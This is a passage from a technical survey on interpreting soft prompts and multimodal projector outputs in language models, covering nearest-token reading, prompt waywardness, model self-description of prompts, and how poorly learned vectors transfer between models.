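Audio is a useful comparison because a speech recording has a known sequence of words. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) applied nearest-token reading to the projector outputs of three speech models. They aligned the vectors with the spoken words and checked whether the nearest tokens were the word itself, a translation of it, or something similar in meaning or sound. At most about half of the words fitted any of these categories.

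The kind of match depended on the model. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use Whisper, a speech encoder whose training included translating speech into English. Their nearest tokens often gave the meaning in English, even for languages the complete system hadn't been trained on. For the French "mort", one of the nearest tokens was "died". Phi-4-Multimodal uses a different encoder, trained only to transcribe. Its nearest tokens tended to spell out sounds, such as "aris" and "ari" for the French "mari" (husband). Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the encoder's training causes this difference, though the three models differ in other ways.

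The vectors may still encode the words that didn't fit any category, since linear classifiers identified the spoken word from Qwen2-Audio's projected vectors with 69.7% accuracy. The categories may also be too broad in some cases, because a word counted as a match in sound if the tokens contained just over half of its sounds in the right order.

In a different kind of speech model, the words become readable only after several layers. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied language models trained on text mixed with short units of sound, each much shorter than a typical word. Using a version of LatentLens, they found the spoken word among the ten closest matches at some layer for about 69% of words in one model, mainly in the middle layers. A single unit of sound doesn't identify a word, so the language model has to combine several.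 Whisper does this before its output reaches the projector.

Here too, the result depended on training. Using the logit lens, Sternberg and colleagues recovered about 49% of words from a model initialized from a text model and trained on sentences that mixed speech and text. They recovered under 4% without the mixed sentences, and about 2% when the model started from random weights.

### Why some studies find content early and others late

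The studies disagree about how soon image or audio content becomes readable, but they also measure different things. The table includes two results from the previous section, Venhoff and colleagues' autoencoders and the pictures that Wybitul and colleagues made from words. It also includes a logit-lens study of Qwen3-Omni by Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*

| Study | Compared with | Counts as a match | First found |
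|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Features of text at the same layer | A leading feature's label fits the picture | Around layer 18 of 26 |
| Fan and colleagues | Output vocabulary | The answer ranks higher with the right sound than with another | About 12% of the way through |
| *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* | Input embeddings | The patch's own object label is in the top five | Input for 2% of object tokens, about 10% after layer 7 |
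| Wybitul and colleagues | One word's vector at the same layer | GPT-5 recognises the generated picture | Layer 1, for more than half of animals |
| Krojer and colleagues | Words in captions, at eight layers | One of five words fits the picture | Input, for most tokens |
| Feucht and colleagues | Output vocabulary, after applying L | An object's word is more probable when the object is present | Layer 0 |

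Some of the late results probably reflect the method. Fan and colleagues swapped the recording while keeping the written question the same, so they could be sure that any difference came from the sound. They found none at the input. But they call early readings with the logit lens noisy by construction, and Feucht and colleagues recovered object words from input vectors where the plain logit lens failed. (The signal in Fan and colleagues' study was also sparse, with only 4% to 30% of audio positions showing the relevant concept.)

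Venhoff and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because they used a separate autoencoder for each layer. The Mid-Layer Leap suggests a possible reason. If a visual token resembles middle-layer text, an early layer's autoencoder may fail on it even though the token is readable. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments on different models, and none of the experiments tested it directly.

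Resemblance to middle-layer text also can't be the whole explanation. If it were, an autoencoder for the matching layer should have worked on Llama-3.1-8B, but Kravets and colleagues found that its visual tokens didn't resemble text at any layer when run through the autoencoders. LatentLens could read most visual tokens in the closely related Llama 3, and matched them to text from much the same layer throughout. The length of the vectors could explain the autoencoders' failure. Llama 3's visual tokens sometimes had norms over 100,000, which doesn't affect the cosine similarity LatentLens uses but can badly disrupt an autoencoder.

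CLIP-Gemma would be a good model for testing both ideas, since autoencoders already exist for every layer of its language model. One could take visual tokens from the first few layers, rescale them to the normal length of text vectors at a middle layer, and pass them through that layer's autoencoder. The inference would be right if this autoencoder reconstructed them well and its labels matched the image, while the early-layer autoencoder still failed on tokens rescaled to its own layer's normal length. As a control, early-layer text should do badly in the middle-layer autoencoder. If both autoencoders failed on the visual tokens, LatentLens's looser standard would more likely explain the disagreement.

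Content that can be read from an input vector may still have no effect until much later layers. The matrix that Feucht and colleagues built can be used to read input vectors, but the heads it was built from are mostly in the late layers. The early layers may also respond less well to a vector that resembles a middle-layer representation of text than to a newly entered word. This could contribute to LLaVA's trouble recalling facts about things it recognises.

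## Whether soft prompts can be read as language

A correct reading is harder to define for a soft prompt than for a visual token. Researchers can check a word read from a visual token against the image, but for a soft prompt they have only the task it makes the model perform.

Lester and colleagues applied nearest-token reading to their soft prompts for T5. The five tokens nearest to a vector tended to be related. One group was "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", and another was forms of "technology". Random vectors from the embedding space had no such groups near them. A task's allowed answers also appeared among the nearest tokens when training had started from random numbers, often near several vectors at once. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, words such as "science" and "engineering" were common among the nearest tokens. About a fifth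 of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science, so the prompt may partly serve to prepare the model for that subject.

The tokens did not form an instruction when read in order, though. Some of the groups may also come from the starting values, because a vector that starts at the embedding of "technology" and moves only a little keeps its neighbours.

### Prompts that spell out a different task

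Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how badly nearest tokens can mislead. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, to perform a task while staying close to a text chosen in advance:

L = L_task + γ · (1/n) Σ ‖v_i − e_i‖²

L_task is the usual loss, v_i is a vector of the soft prompt, e_i is the embedding of the corresponding token in the chosen text, and n is the number of tokens. The constant γ, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the pull.

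The tasks were to sort film reviews by sentiment into two classes (SST-2) or five (SST-5), sort news by topic (AGNews), separate subjective from objective sentences (Subj), and identify what type of answer a question calls for (TREC). The 62 chosen texts were instructions for unrelated tasks and random sentences, including a piece of computer code. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary soft prompts of the same length from the same starting values. The table shows averages over all the texts.

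| Task | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, prompt pulled towards a text | Overlap of nearest tokens with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% generally means that one word is wrong. Average accuracy never fell by more than two points. One prompt sorted news with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest tokens were, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Khashabi and colleagues call this mismatch "prompt waywardness".

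Soft prompts pulled towards a correct description of their task did no better than those pulled towards irrelevant text. The mismatch between text and task was easier to produce in larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss of accuracy was 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights. Very short texts were harder to match. The overlap stayed below 60% for texts of four tokens, but for those of 14 or more it was nearly perfect and accuracy fell only slightly.

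The earlier toy model shows how this is possible. The vectors (4, 2, 1.9) and (4, 9, 0) both have "apples" as their nearest token, but the colour unit outputs 0.1 for the first and 9 for the second. Every token is surrounded by a region of vectors that have it as their nearest token, and the layers can respond very differently to points within that region. A real soft prompt has far more coordinates to vary and passes through many more layers.

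Nearest tokens therefore can't fully explain a soft prompt, since the same tokens fit prompts for quite different tasks. An added loss produced the misleading text here, so this doesn't show that ordinary training often does the same. A faithful description may still exist. Two prompts that both spell out the instruction about facts, one for news and one for film reviews, must differ somewhere, because the frozen model responds to them differently. Nearest-token reading discards those differences, and Khashabi and colleagues leave open whether a better method could recover them. In their examples, the nearest tokens sometimes still reflected the task. A prompt for SST-5 that should have spelled "passive sheep" came out as "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of that task's labels.

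A reading of a soft prompt can succeed in three separate ways. It can sound sensible to a person, or it can predict the model's behaviour, ideally including mistakes that nobody would guess from the name of the task. It can also have the same effect as the soft prompt when given to the model as ordinary text. For example, the nearest tokens of a wayward prompt may sound sensible without predicting anything about the model's behaviour.

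### How unlike text soft prompts are

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, argue that even comparing soft prompts with text may mislead. They found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They also warn that prompts nobody can read could let malicious actors manipulate a deployed model.

In the waywardness experiment, however, soft prompts very close to ordinary text worked nearly as well as others. Training often seems to leave soft prompts far from text, but they don't seem to need that distance to work. Distance also doesn't rule out reading them as language, because visual tokens far from every token embedding can still resemble contextual representations.

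Some evidence suggests that soft prompts work differently from instructions inside the model. According to *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), written prompts changed the model's representations of whole sentences around layer 12, while soft prompts did not. Soft prompts acted in later layers, at the last token. There they made the classes of their own task easier to separate than instructions did, but made the vectors much less useful for unrelated tasks. A text that has the same effect as a soft prompt could therefore still be a poor account of how the soft prompt works.

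A soft prompt may have no equivalent text of the same length. Petrov and colleagues found that a free vector can lead to continuations that no single token produces.

### Having the model describe the prompt

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) introduces InSPEcT, a method for getting a model to describe a soft prompt in words. InSPEcT first runs the model on the soft prompt and records the vectors computed at the prompt's positions in one layer. In a second run, the model reads a few examples of task descriptions, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", followed by a row of placeholders. InSPEcT replaces the vectors at the placeholders with the recorded ones, and the model continues the text. If the method works, the continuation describes the soft prompt's task.

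Ramati and colleagues trained 12 soft prompts per task for Llama 2 7B, with 7 to 56 vectors each. One description of an SST-2 prompt was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The descriptions generally became more accurate during training as the prompts' task accuracy rose, and longer prompts gave better descriptions. Prompts of seven vectors often gave vague descriptions, and the researchers left TREC out because both the prompts and their descriptions were poor.

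Training a classification prompt makes the model more likely to write the task's labels, so part of this success may come from the recorded vectors favouring those words without describing anything. In the second run, which had no example descriptions, vectors from an AGNews prompt produced the right topics, "World! Business! Technology!", but the list continued with fashion, travel and gaming.

The method also did well at the harder task of predicting a flaw. Ramati and colleagues trained prompts on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. Some words in SNLI give away the correct label. The researchers had the model state which features it would use for each label. When its answer contained one of these words, the model also tended to choose the associated label too often for sentences containing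 that word, but on average it had no such bias when the word was missing from its answer. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain information about the model's behaviour. However, the analysis pools prompts from different stages of training, so the words and the bias could both simply appear as training proceeds.

As replacements for the soft prompt, the descriptions were unreliable:

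| Task | Description from InSPEcT | Accuracy, soft prompt | Accuracy, description as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | A list of five topics | 95% | 8.4% |
| SST-2 | Identify the sentiment: positive, negative or neutral | 90% | 75% |
| Subj | An explanation of the word "subjective" | 96% | 62% |

Random guessing would get about 25% on AGNews, so the model was probably not answering with a label. Ramati and colleagues note that the descriptions don't necessarily make the model produce explicit labels and aren't intended as replacements. A person can infer a prompt's purpose from a list of topics even when that list doesn't make the model perform the task.

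### A trained translator

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) point out in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* that InSPEcT produces nonsense for most choices of its two layers. Finding a good pair for Llama-3.1-8B means trying 1,024 combinations and keeping the one whose output best matches the correct description. Someone who doesn't know what a soft prompt does can't run this search on it, so they would have to use a pair chosen on other prompts, which might not work.

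Kongsomjit and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to read a soft prompt of 20 vectors and describe the prompt's task. They trained one version on soft prompts for thousands of synthetic classification tasks with five labels each. On new tasks of this kind, it recovered 80% of the labels, while InSPEcT recovered none.

A more general version learned from 539 tasks, such as summarising and writing questions. To test whether its descriptions reproduced the soft prompts' effect, the researchers gave the descriptions to the original model as text and measured how much its output overlapped with the correct answers. The soft prompts scored about 0.70. The translated descriptions scored 0.22, or 32% of the soft prompts' score, and InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13% of it.

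The 32% figure understates how well the translator works. On the training tasks, the original written instructions also scored only about 0.2. Most of the gap therefore arises because even a correct description helps the model much less than a soft prompt trained on hundreds of examples, which can also teach the exact form of the answers, and not because translation loses information. But the researchers generated ten descriptions per task and kept the one that worked best on its training examples, so the score overstates what a single description would achieve.

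The translator's mistakes can be hard to notice. For SST-5, it wrote a fluent instruction to label sentences as "INVITATION", "RETWEET" or "INFO", labels that have nothing to do with film reviews. For Subj, it got both labels right but wrongly described the text as reviews of food products on Amazon.

A deeper limit comes from the training data, which pairs each soft prompt with a description of the intended task. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that the translator learns what a task is but not how the soft prompt solves it. If one prompt solved SNLI by relying on giveaway words and another by comparing the sentences, both would have the same description in training. This training doesn't teach the translator to report the shortcut, or a hidden purpose trained into a prompt. Wayward prompts would be a useful test for both the translator and InSPEcT, because a good method should describe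 the task a prompt performs, whatever text its vectors lie close to.

### Training prompts to be readable

Another approach makes readability part of the training. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that a prompt's words should reflect what the prompt does and that a person should be able to understand them. In their main experiments, they trained prompts made of real tokens, so the vectors corresponded exactly to the words. The reward combined accuracy with fluency, which they measured by the probability GPT-2 XL assigned to the text.

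For SST-2 with DistilGPT2, a small model, rewarding only accuracy produced the prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which reached 81% accuracy. Adding a small reward for fluency gave "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" and 71%. Rewarding only fluency gave "Site Style Set Style :" and 50%. This last result doesn't support the fundamental trade-off between performance and readability that Patel and colleagues infer, because accuracy no longer counted towards the reward. The remaining evidence on this task is a drop of about ten points in one small model, and the more fluent prompt was no easier to understand. GPT-2 XL also assigns high probability to repetitive text, and one longer prompt was mostly the word "Info". Continuous vectors aren't the only obstacle to reading prompts, because these prompts consist of ordinary English words and are still unreadable.

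The same paper includes a soft prompt experiment in which the nearest tokens may have been more informative than they looked. The tokens for several 100-vector BoolQ prompts were mostly Romanian words and fragments, with "yes" appearing repeatedly. T5-small answered 38% of the questions correctly without a prompt and 62% with the best one. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model always answered "no" without the prompt and always "yes" with it. If so, the prompt had learned only to make the model answer "yes", and that word was among the nearest tokens.

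### Soft prompts inside a sentence

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes training embeddings for new words that people can use in ordinary sentences. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) applies a similar idea to soft prompts of four vectors in Gemma 3 4B. Each prompt was trained to make the model behave as it would with a written instruction, such as "Be concise.", so a reading of the prompt could be checked against that instruction.

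In the usual position, before the user's message, the soft prompt closed 97% of the gap between the model's outputs with and without the instruction. Its nearest tokens included "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. When asked what the prompt meant, the model gave answers that included "Rewrite." A different prompt, which made the model reply in Spanish, also made it describe the prompt in Spanish.

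The alternative trained the vectors inside frames such as "Be ___." and "You should ___.", sampling a different frame at each step. This closed 99% of the gap, and the model now described the prompts as "Be concise." and "Please respond in Spanish." A companion summary, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), reports that it also worked for a prompt that produced wrong answers.

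A sparse autoencoder at layer 17 gave a similar result. The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features. The ordinary soft prompt activated five of these, mostly detectors of noise and anomalies, while the soft prompt trained in frames activated 36, including features for brevity and summaries. This is a clear improvement, but the prompt trained in frames still did not activate most of the instruction's features.

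The soft prompt was trained to copy the instruction "Be concise.", so that sentence sounds sensible and reproduces the prompt's effect. This is an easy case because a short English sentence with the right effect existed before training began. A prompt trained on thousands of labelled examples may have no such sentence.

A harder case used a style of writing as the target. The researchers added a fixed direction to the model's internal vectors, which made it write dramatic literary prose, and trained soft prompts to match the result. This time the soft prompts worked less well with the frames, closing 66% of the gap compared with 76% in the usual position. The model's descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", a name it seems to have made up. These suggest the style reasonably well, but there is no correct answer to compare them with.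 Giving the model "Emulate J.G. Ballard." as an ordinary instruction and measuring how much of the gap it closes would be a better test than judging how apt it sounds.

### Nearest tokens that partly worked

Patel and colleagues state that replacing a soft prompt with its nearest tokens removes all of its benefit. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (September 2026) provides a partial exception. It trained soft prompts of one to three vectors for Qwen3-VL-8B, a frozen model that accepts images and text, to find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs. Each prompt was trained on only ten labelled images.

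On a 100-point scale for how accurately it locates and labels objects, the model averaged 8.9 over nine datasets without a soft prompt, 13.1 with one, and 9.9 with each of the prompt's vectors replaced by its nearest token. The replacement therefore kept about a quarter of the benefit on average, although the paper's main text describes it as keeping most. It kept about a third of the benefit on six datasets and did worse than no prompt on two, and on the last one nothing worked.

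The starting values probably explain why any of the benefit survived. Every vector began as the embedding of a space character, and its nearest tokens stayed close to that starting point. The written request, which named the objects to find, also remained in the input, so the vectors had only a small adjustment to make. Any extra token in that position might help a little, which could be tested by inserting untrained spaces or random tokens. In any case, these tokens are hardly readable. They reproduce part of the effect but mean nothing to a person, whereas a wayward prompt reads as a clear sentence unrelated to its effect.

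When the researchers removed the object's name from the request, the vectors had to supply it. The image patches nearest to the vectors then showed the object, but the nearest text tokens were still close to where the vectors had started, so a search through words alone would have missed what the vectors had learned.

The paper also turned soft prompts into written instructions. With the soft prompt active, the model described the objects in the training images, and a second step condensed these descriptions into one instruction. Over 20 datasets the instructions scored 12.5, as good as the best method designed to search for written prompts. But the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so nearly all of the instructions' value came from describing the images. Other attempts to translate soft prompts also need a control that leaves out the soft prompt.

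A small experiment without images shows that a model's description of a soft prompt can depend heavily on how it is asked. For each of four versions of an arithmetic task, the researchers trained ten vectors to make a 2-billion-weight model add or multiply the numbers that followed. Accuracy was between 86% and 100%. The nearest token to all 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol, so it did not reveal which operation they performed. When the researchers asked about the vectors alone, the model wrote incoherent fragments. When the question also included numbers after the vectors, as in training, the model often named the operation correctly, but it may have been describing what the vectors made it do with the numbers. It most often described the prompt for adding one-digit numbers as continuing a sequence, even though that prompt worked 96% of the time.

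## Where learned inputs fail

Soft prompts and projectors fail in several different ways, which researchers often group under the word "brittle". A soft prompt may work in one model and fail in another, or its performance may vary greatly with the random seed. A projector may discard the detail needed to answer a question, or keep it in a form that the language model doesn't use. These failures have different causes, so evidence of one doesn't show that the others occur.

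### Vectors that work in only one model

*Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learned vectors carry over between three models that take written prompts: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images; OWL-v2, which finds objects in images; and a version of CLIP that classifies images. For each of 40 things, such as a sombrero or a toy duck, the researchers kept the models frozen and used eight pictures to train vectors that stood in for a new word in the prompt.

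Each vector v started at the embedding of an anchor word a. Training could move it only a limited distance:

‖v − a‖ ≤ δ × (distance from a to the nearest other word)

With δ at 0.5, the anchor remains the nearest word. If the closest other word is 2 units from the anchor, v can move at most 1 unit, so it stays at least 1 unit from every other word. The experiments trained 4,800 embeddings, varying the concept, anchor, model and δ. Performance stopped improving once δ reached about 0.5, and unrelated anchors worked as well as the concept's own name. One vector had "cat" as its nearest word but made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Prompt waywardness therefore also occurs in models that generate and recognise images.

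The researchers moved vectors between models using a matrix fitted to map each word's embedding in one model as close as possible to the same word's embedding in another. The models share more than 40,000 words. In the table, 100% would mean that a moved vector did as well as one trained directly for the new task. Training here had no distance limit, and each figure is from the best of four datasets.

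| Trained for | Used for generation | Used for detection | Used for classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | – | 28% | 59% |
| Detection | 30% | – | 26% |
| Classification | 84% | 28% | – |

The matrix was good enough to transfer the embeddings of ordinary words. Embeddings of words not used to fit it worked nearly as well in the new model as in their original one, even with small random changes added. Replacing the matrix with a two-layer network made trained vectors transfer slightly worse. Trabucco and colleagues compare the trained vectors to adversarial attacks, which are small changes optimised to exploit a particular model.

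The toy model shows how words can transfer between models while trained vectors fail. If we add a fourth coordinate that is zero for every word, one version of the model can add it to the colour unit and another can subtract it, and the two will behave identically on text. A trained vector of (4, 0, 3, 6) is nearest to "bananas", but the first version's colour unit outputs 0 − 3 + 6 = 3, the value for apples. The second outputs 0 − 3 − 6 = −9, which is further towards yellow than the value for bananas. Real word embeddings probably vary at least slightly in every direction, so the difference is less sharp in practice. More generally, inputs optimised outside the range of ordinary text can produce behaviour that training on text did not cover.

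Every transfer in this study also changed the task, which may explain part of the loss. Vectors trained for classification let Stable Diffusion draw common categories but not the fine details of particular objects, which classification doesn't require.

### Moving soft prompts between language models

Experiments with text avoid this problem by keeping the task the same. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) copied soft prompts directly between models whose embeddings have the same length, and found that they transferred extremely poorly. The exception was transfer between a model and a smaller one distilled from it, probably because the smaller model's embeddings started as copies of the larger one's. Converting the vectors to their nearest words didn't help, since this cut accuracy from 48.26% to 1.21% even in the model that the prompt was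 trained on.

A learned translation could in principle do better. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two ways to train one. The first trains it to bring the translated prompt close to a prompt already trained for the same task on the new model. The second trains it to lower the new model's loss on the task. The first method would penalise a translated prompt that works well but lies far from the trained one, and very different vectors can do the same job, as Kuratov and colleagues found for stored texts.

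A baseline in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) instead fits the translation to words in both models' vocabularies. Fitting it this way requires no trained prompts, but Trabucco and colleagues' results suggest that a translation can be accurate for words and still fail for trained vectors.

Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, translated prompts without using task data or pairs of matching prompts. In their best settings, 88.9% of the translated prompts beat the baselines, though this figure doesn't measure how much performance the prompts kept. The paper reports considerable room for improvement.

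Soft prompts can also transfer poorly to a newer model from the same developer. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* loaded its object-finding prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B unchanged into Qwen3.5-9B. The newer model's average score rose from 9.9 to 10.7, well below the 14.7 that the original model reached with the prompts. The prompts raised the newer model's score on 13 datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, and lowered it on seven, by an average of 3.1.

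Written instructions made from the same soft prompts did worse, with an average of 9.3 in the newer model, so turning a soft prompt into text doesn't necessarily make it more portable. (In this second comparison, the paper gives the moved vectors 11.6 instead of 10.7 for what it describes as the same procedure. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain.)

### Seeds, starting values and positions

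With a large model and plenty of data, different training runs can give very similar results. When Lester and colleagues trained five soft prompts per SuperGLUE task on T5-XXL, choosing the best one for each task gave a score only 0.5 points higher than the average prompt's.

Results are much less stable with little data. The object-finding prompts had ten training images per dataset, and their scores varied by 20% to 28% between seeds. The starting values mattered too:

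| Starting value | Average over nine datasets | Lacrosse photographs | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 8.9 | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| A space character | 12.4 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| Random numbers | 9.9 | 21.2 | 8.4 |
| Words describing the task | 9.6 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Names of the objects | 9.0 | 13.6 | 5.3 |
| Average of all word embeddings | 7.5 | 14.4 | 6.7 |

The paper's explanation is that a space leaves the meaning of the request unchanged, so training starts from the model's normal behaviour. Starting from the average embedding gave the lowest validation loss on every dataset but the worst average score. The loss measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer's text, which is evidently a poor guide to how well the model finds objects.

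The number of vectors can matter even more. On one plant dataset, a prompt of eight vectors scored 5.9, compared with 27.6 for no prompt. Position also mattered. Vectors between the image and the text averaged 12.4, those before both averaged 9.6, and the worst arrangement averaged 6.9. These are single runs, and the researchers trained a new prompt for each arrangement, so the results show that training is sensitive to position but not whether a trained prompt would still work after being moved.

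Choosing settings is difficult with so few images. When the researchers repeated the work on Gemma-4-12B, they set aside some of the ten images to choose between settings. The chosen prompts beat the unprompted model by an average of 11.0 points on the set-aside images, but by only 0.8 on the test images. On three of the eight datasets in this comparison, the chosen prompts did worse than no prompt.

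Changing the text around a learned input can also change the result. For example, Frozen's accuracy at choosing between two invented names depended heavily on a written instruction that listed them.

### Disturbing the vectors or the picture

Researchers also test stability by changing a learned vector after training. The effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. In Trabucco and colleagues' experiments, small random changes to word embeddings did little harm, while optimised changes completely replaced a word's meaning. In Masry and colleagues' experiments, adding noise to the image encoder's output halved the average score of a model with an ordinary projector.

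In *Understanding the Visual Projection Space of Multimodal LLMs*, Jeong and Song made controlled changes to projected vectors in LLaVA, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-2. The vectors lay in narrow, low-dimensional cones. In some systems they largely determined the output, while in others they constrained it less, so language models may have no common level of sensitivity to visual tokens. The systems also differ in their connectors and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the language model.

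Changing the image itself tests the whole system. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) applies 27 small changes to each image, including shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of 30 degrees. Such tests have to account for changes that alter the correct answer to some questions. Rotating an image, for example, may change which ball is on the left but not whether the image contains an elephant.

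A model's internal processing can also be unstable even when its answer is stable. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), rotating the picture lowered the cosine similarity between one set of internal vectors and the originals to about 0.96 in one model and 0.94 in a larger one. A larger model therefore isn't necessarily more stable internally.

### Familiar tasks in unfamiliar domains

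Soft prompts can also be more robust than fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues trained T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, using either a soft prompt or full fine-tuning, then tested it on other collections without further training. Scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Test collection | Source of the text | Fine-tuning | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
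| SQuAD (training domain) | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical papers | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

The soft prompt did better than fine-tuning on four of the six new collections, but its average advantage comes almost entirely from TextbookQA. Without TextbookQA, the soft prompt scored 0.1 lower on average. In a second test, the model had to recognise sentences with the same meaning. A soft prompt trained on questions from the website Quora reached 76.3% accuracy on news sentences, compared with 73.1% for fine-tuning. The two methods were nearly equal when trained on the news sentences and tested on the Quora questions.

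Fixed weights could help by limiting how far training can fit accidental patterns. Suppose the answer in the training articles is often the first date in the paragraph. Fine-tuning can alter any layer to look for first dates, which weakens the general reading skills that textbooks require. A soft prompt must work through the existing layers and can't change how they match one word with another. Lester and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder to memorise particular words and misleading correlations.

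Harder doesn't mean impossible, though. Ramati and colleagues' soft prompts for SNLI seem to have picked up on words that gave away the label.

In the object-finding study, the LoRA setting that matched the soft prompts' accuracy lowered the model's score on general questions about images by 35%. The soft prompts caused no loss, but only because the researchers removed them before asking the general questions. A LoRA update can also be switched off if it is kept separate from the original weights. Testing each one while it is in place would be a fairer way to compare how much they disturb the model's other abilities.

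A soft prompt applies the same learned vectors to every input, which may hurt performance where the model already does well. The same paper trained vectors for a frozen robot policy from ten demonstrations per task. On two tasks that the robot could barely do, success rose from 5.0% to 23.3% and 31.7%, but on opening a drawer it fell from 30.0% to 21.7%. That drop is only about five trials out of 60, so it could be due to chance. Stopping training early raised the rate to 45.0%, while LoRA reached at least 66.7%.

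A frozen model may sometimes lack the knowledge that a new domain needs. The paper draws this conclusion from results on medical images, where neither soft prompts nor LoRA scored above 1 point, while a specialised object detector fine-tuned on the same ten images per dataset scored 35.3. Because LoRA adapts the model's weights, its failure shows at least that frozen weights were not the only obstacle.

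### New tasks for a caption-trained projector

A projector trained on captions may not pass on the number or position of objects in an image, which the language model needs to count or locate them. This makes counting and locating objects harder for a projector than a change of domain is for Lester and colleagues' soft prompt. When the domain changed, the task was still to find an answer in a passage, and T5 received every word of that passage.

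Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models*, point out that projectors are often trained mainly to help the language model write captions. A caption such as "apples on a table" is equally correct for three apples or seven, so it does little to train the projector to distinguish them. In Merullo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-J answered "how many" questions worse with CLIP's visual tokens than with no image. Training on another task can change what the projector supplies, as Krojer and colleagues showed with location questions.

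Freezing the language model preserves its ability to use information, but it doesn't help here, because the weakness is in the trained part and freezing can't recover information that never reaches the model.

### What a projector loses

*Lost in Embeddings* tried to measure this loss in three systems whose language models had also been trained on images. For each picture, it first used the encoder's output to find the 100 most similar pictures, then checked how many were still among the 100 most similar in the projector's output. It also used each set of vectors to search for photographs of the same bird species. The last two columns show how often the top five results included a match.

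| System | Neighbours kept | Same species found, before projector | Same species found, after projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL's projector changed the arrangement most, yet it made the search more than twice as successful. A projector can therefore change which pictures are nearest to each other without losing information. For example, if three pictures have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is nearest to the first. Tripling the first coordinate moves the second picture to (3, 0), which makes the third the nearest, but dividing that coordinate by three recovers the original vectors exactly.

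Venhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA's projected image vectors were nearly orthogonal to its word embeddings, although LLaVA can describe pictures well. So a projected vector's dissimilarity to word embeddings is not a sign of lost information either.

A more direct test is to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the projector's output. *Lost in Embeddings* trained a separate network to do this for each system. On COCO pictures, the average error was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers had standardized the vectors, so if these errors are averages per coordinate, always guessing the average vector would give an error of about 1. In that case, the network for Qwen2.5-VL recovered essentially nothing, even though Qwen2.5-VL's projected vectors were clearly useful for finding birds.

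The reconstruction networks may cause part of the error. Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL combine several patches into each visual token, so the researchers used transformers to reconstruct the patches, while LLaVA needed only a simpler network. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, its reconstruction error on one dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.237. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the error comes from the projector and how much from the network used to reverse it.

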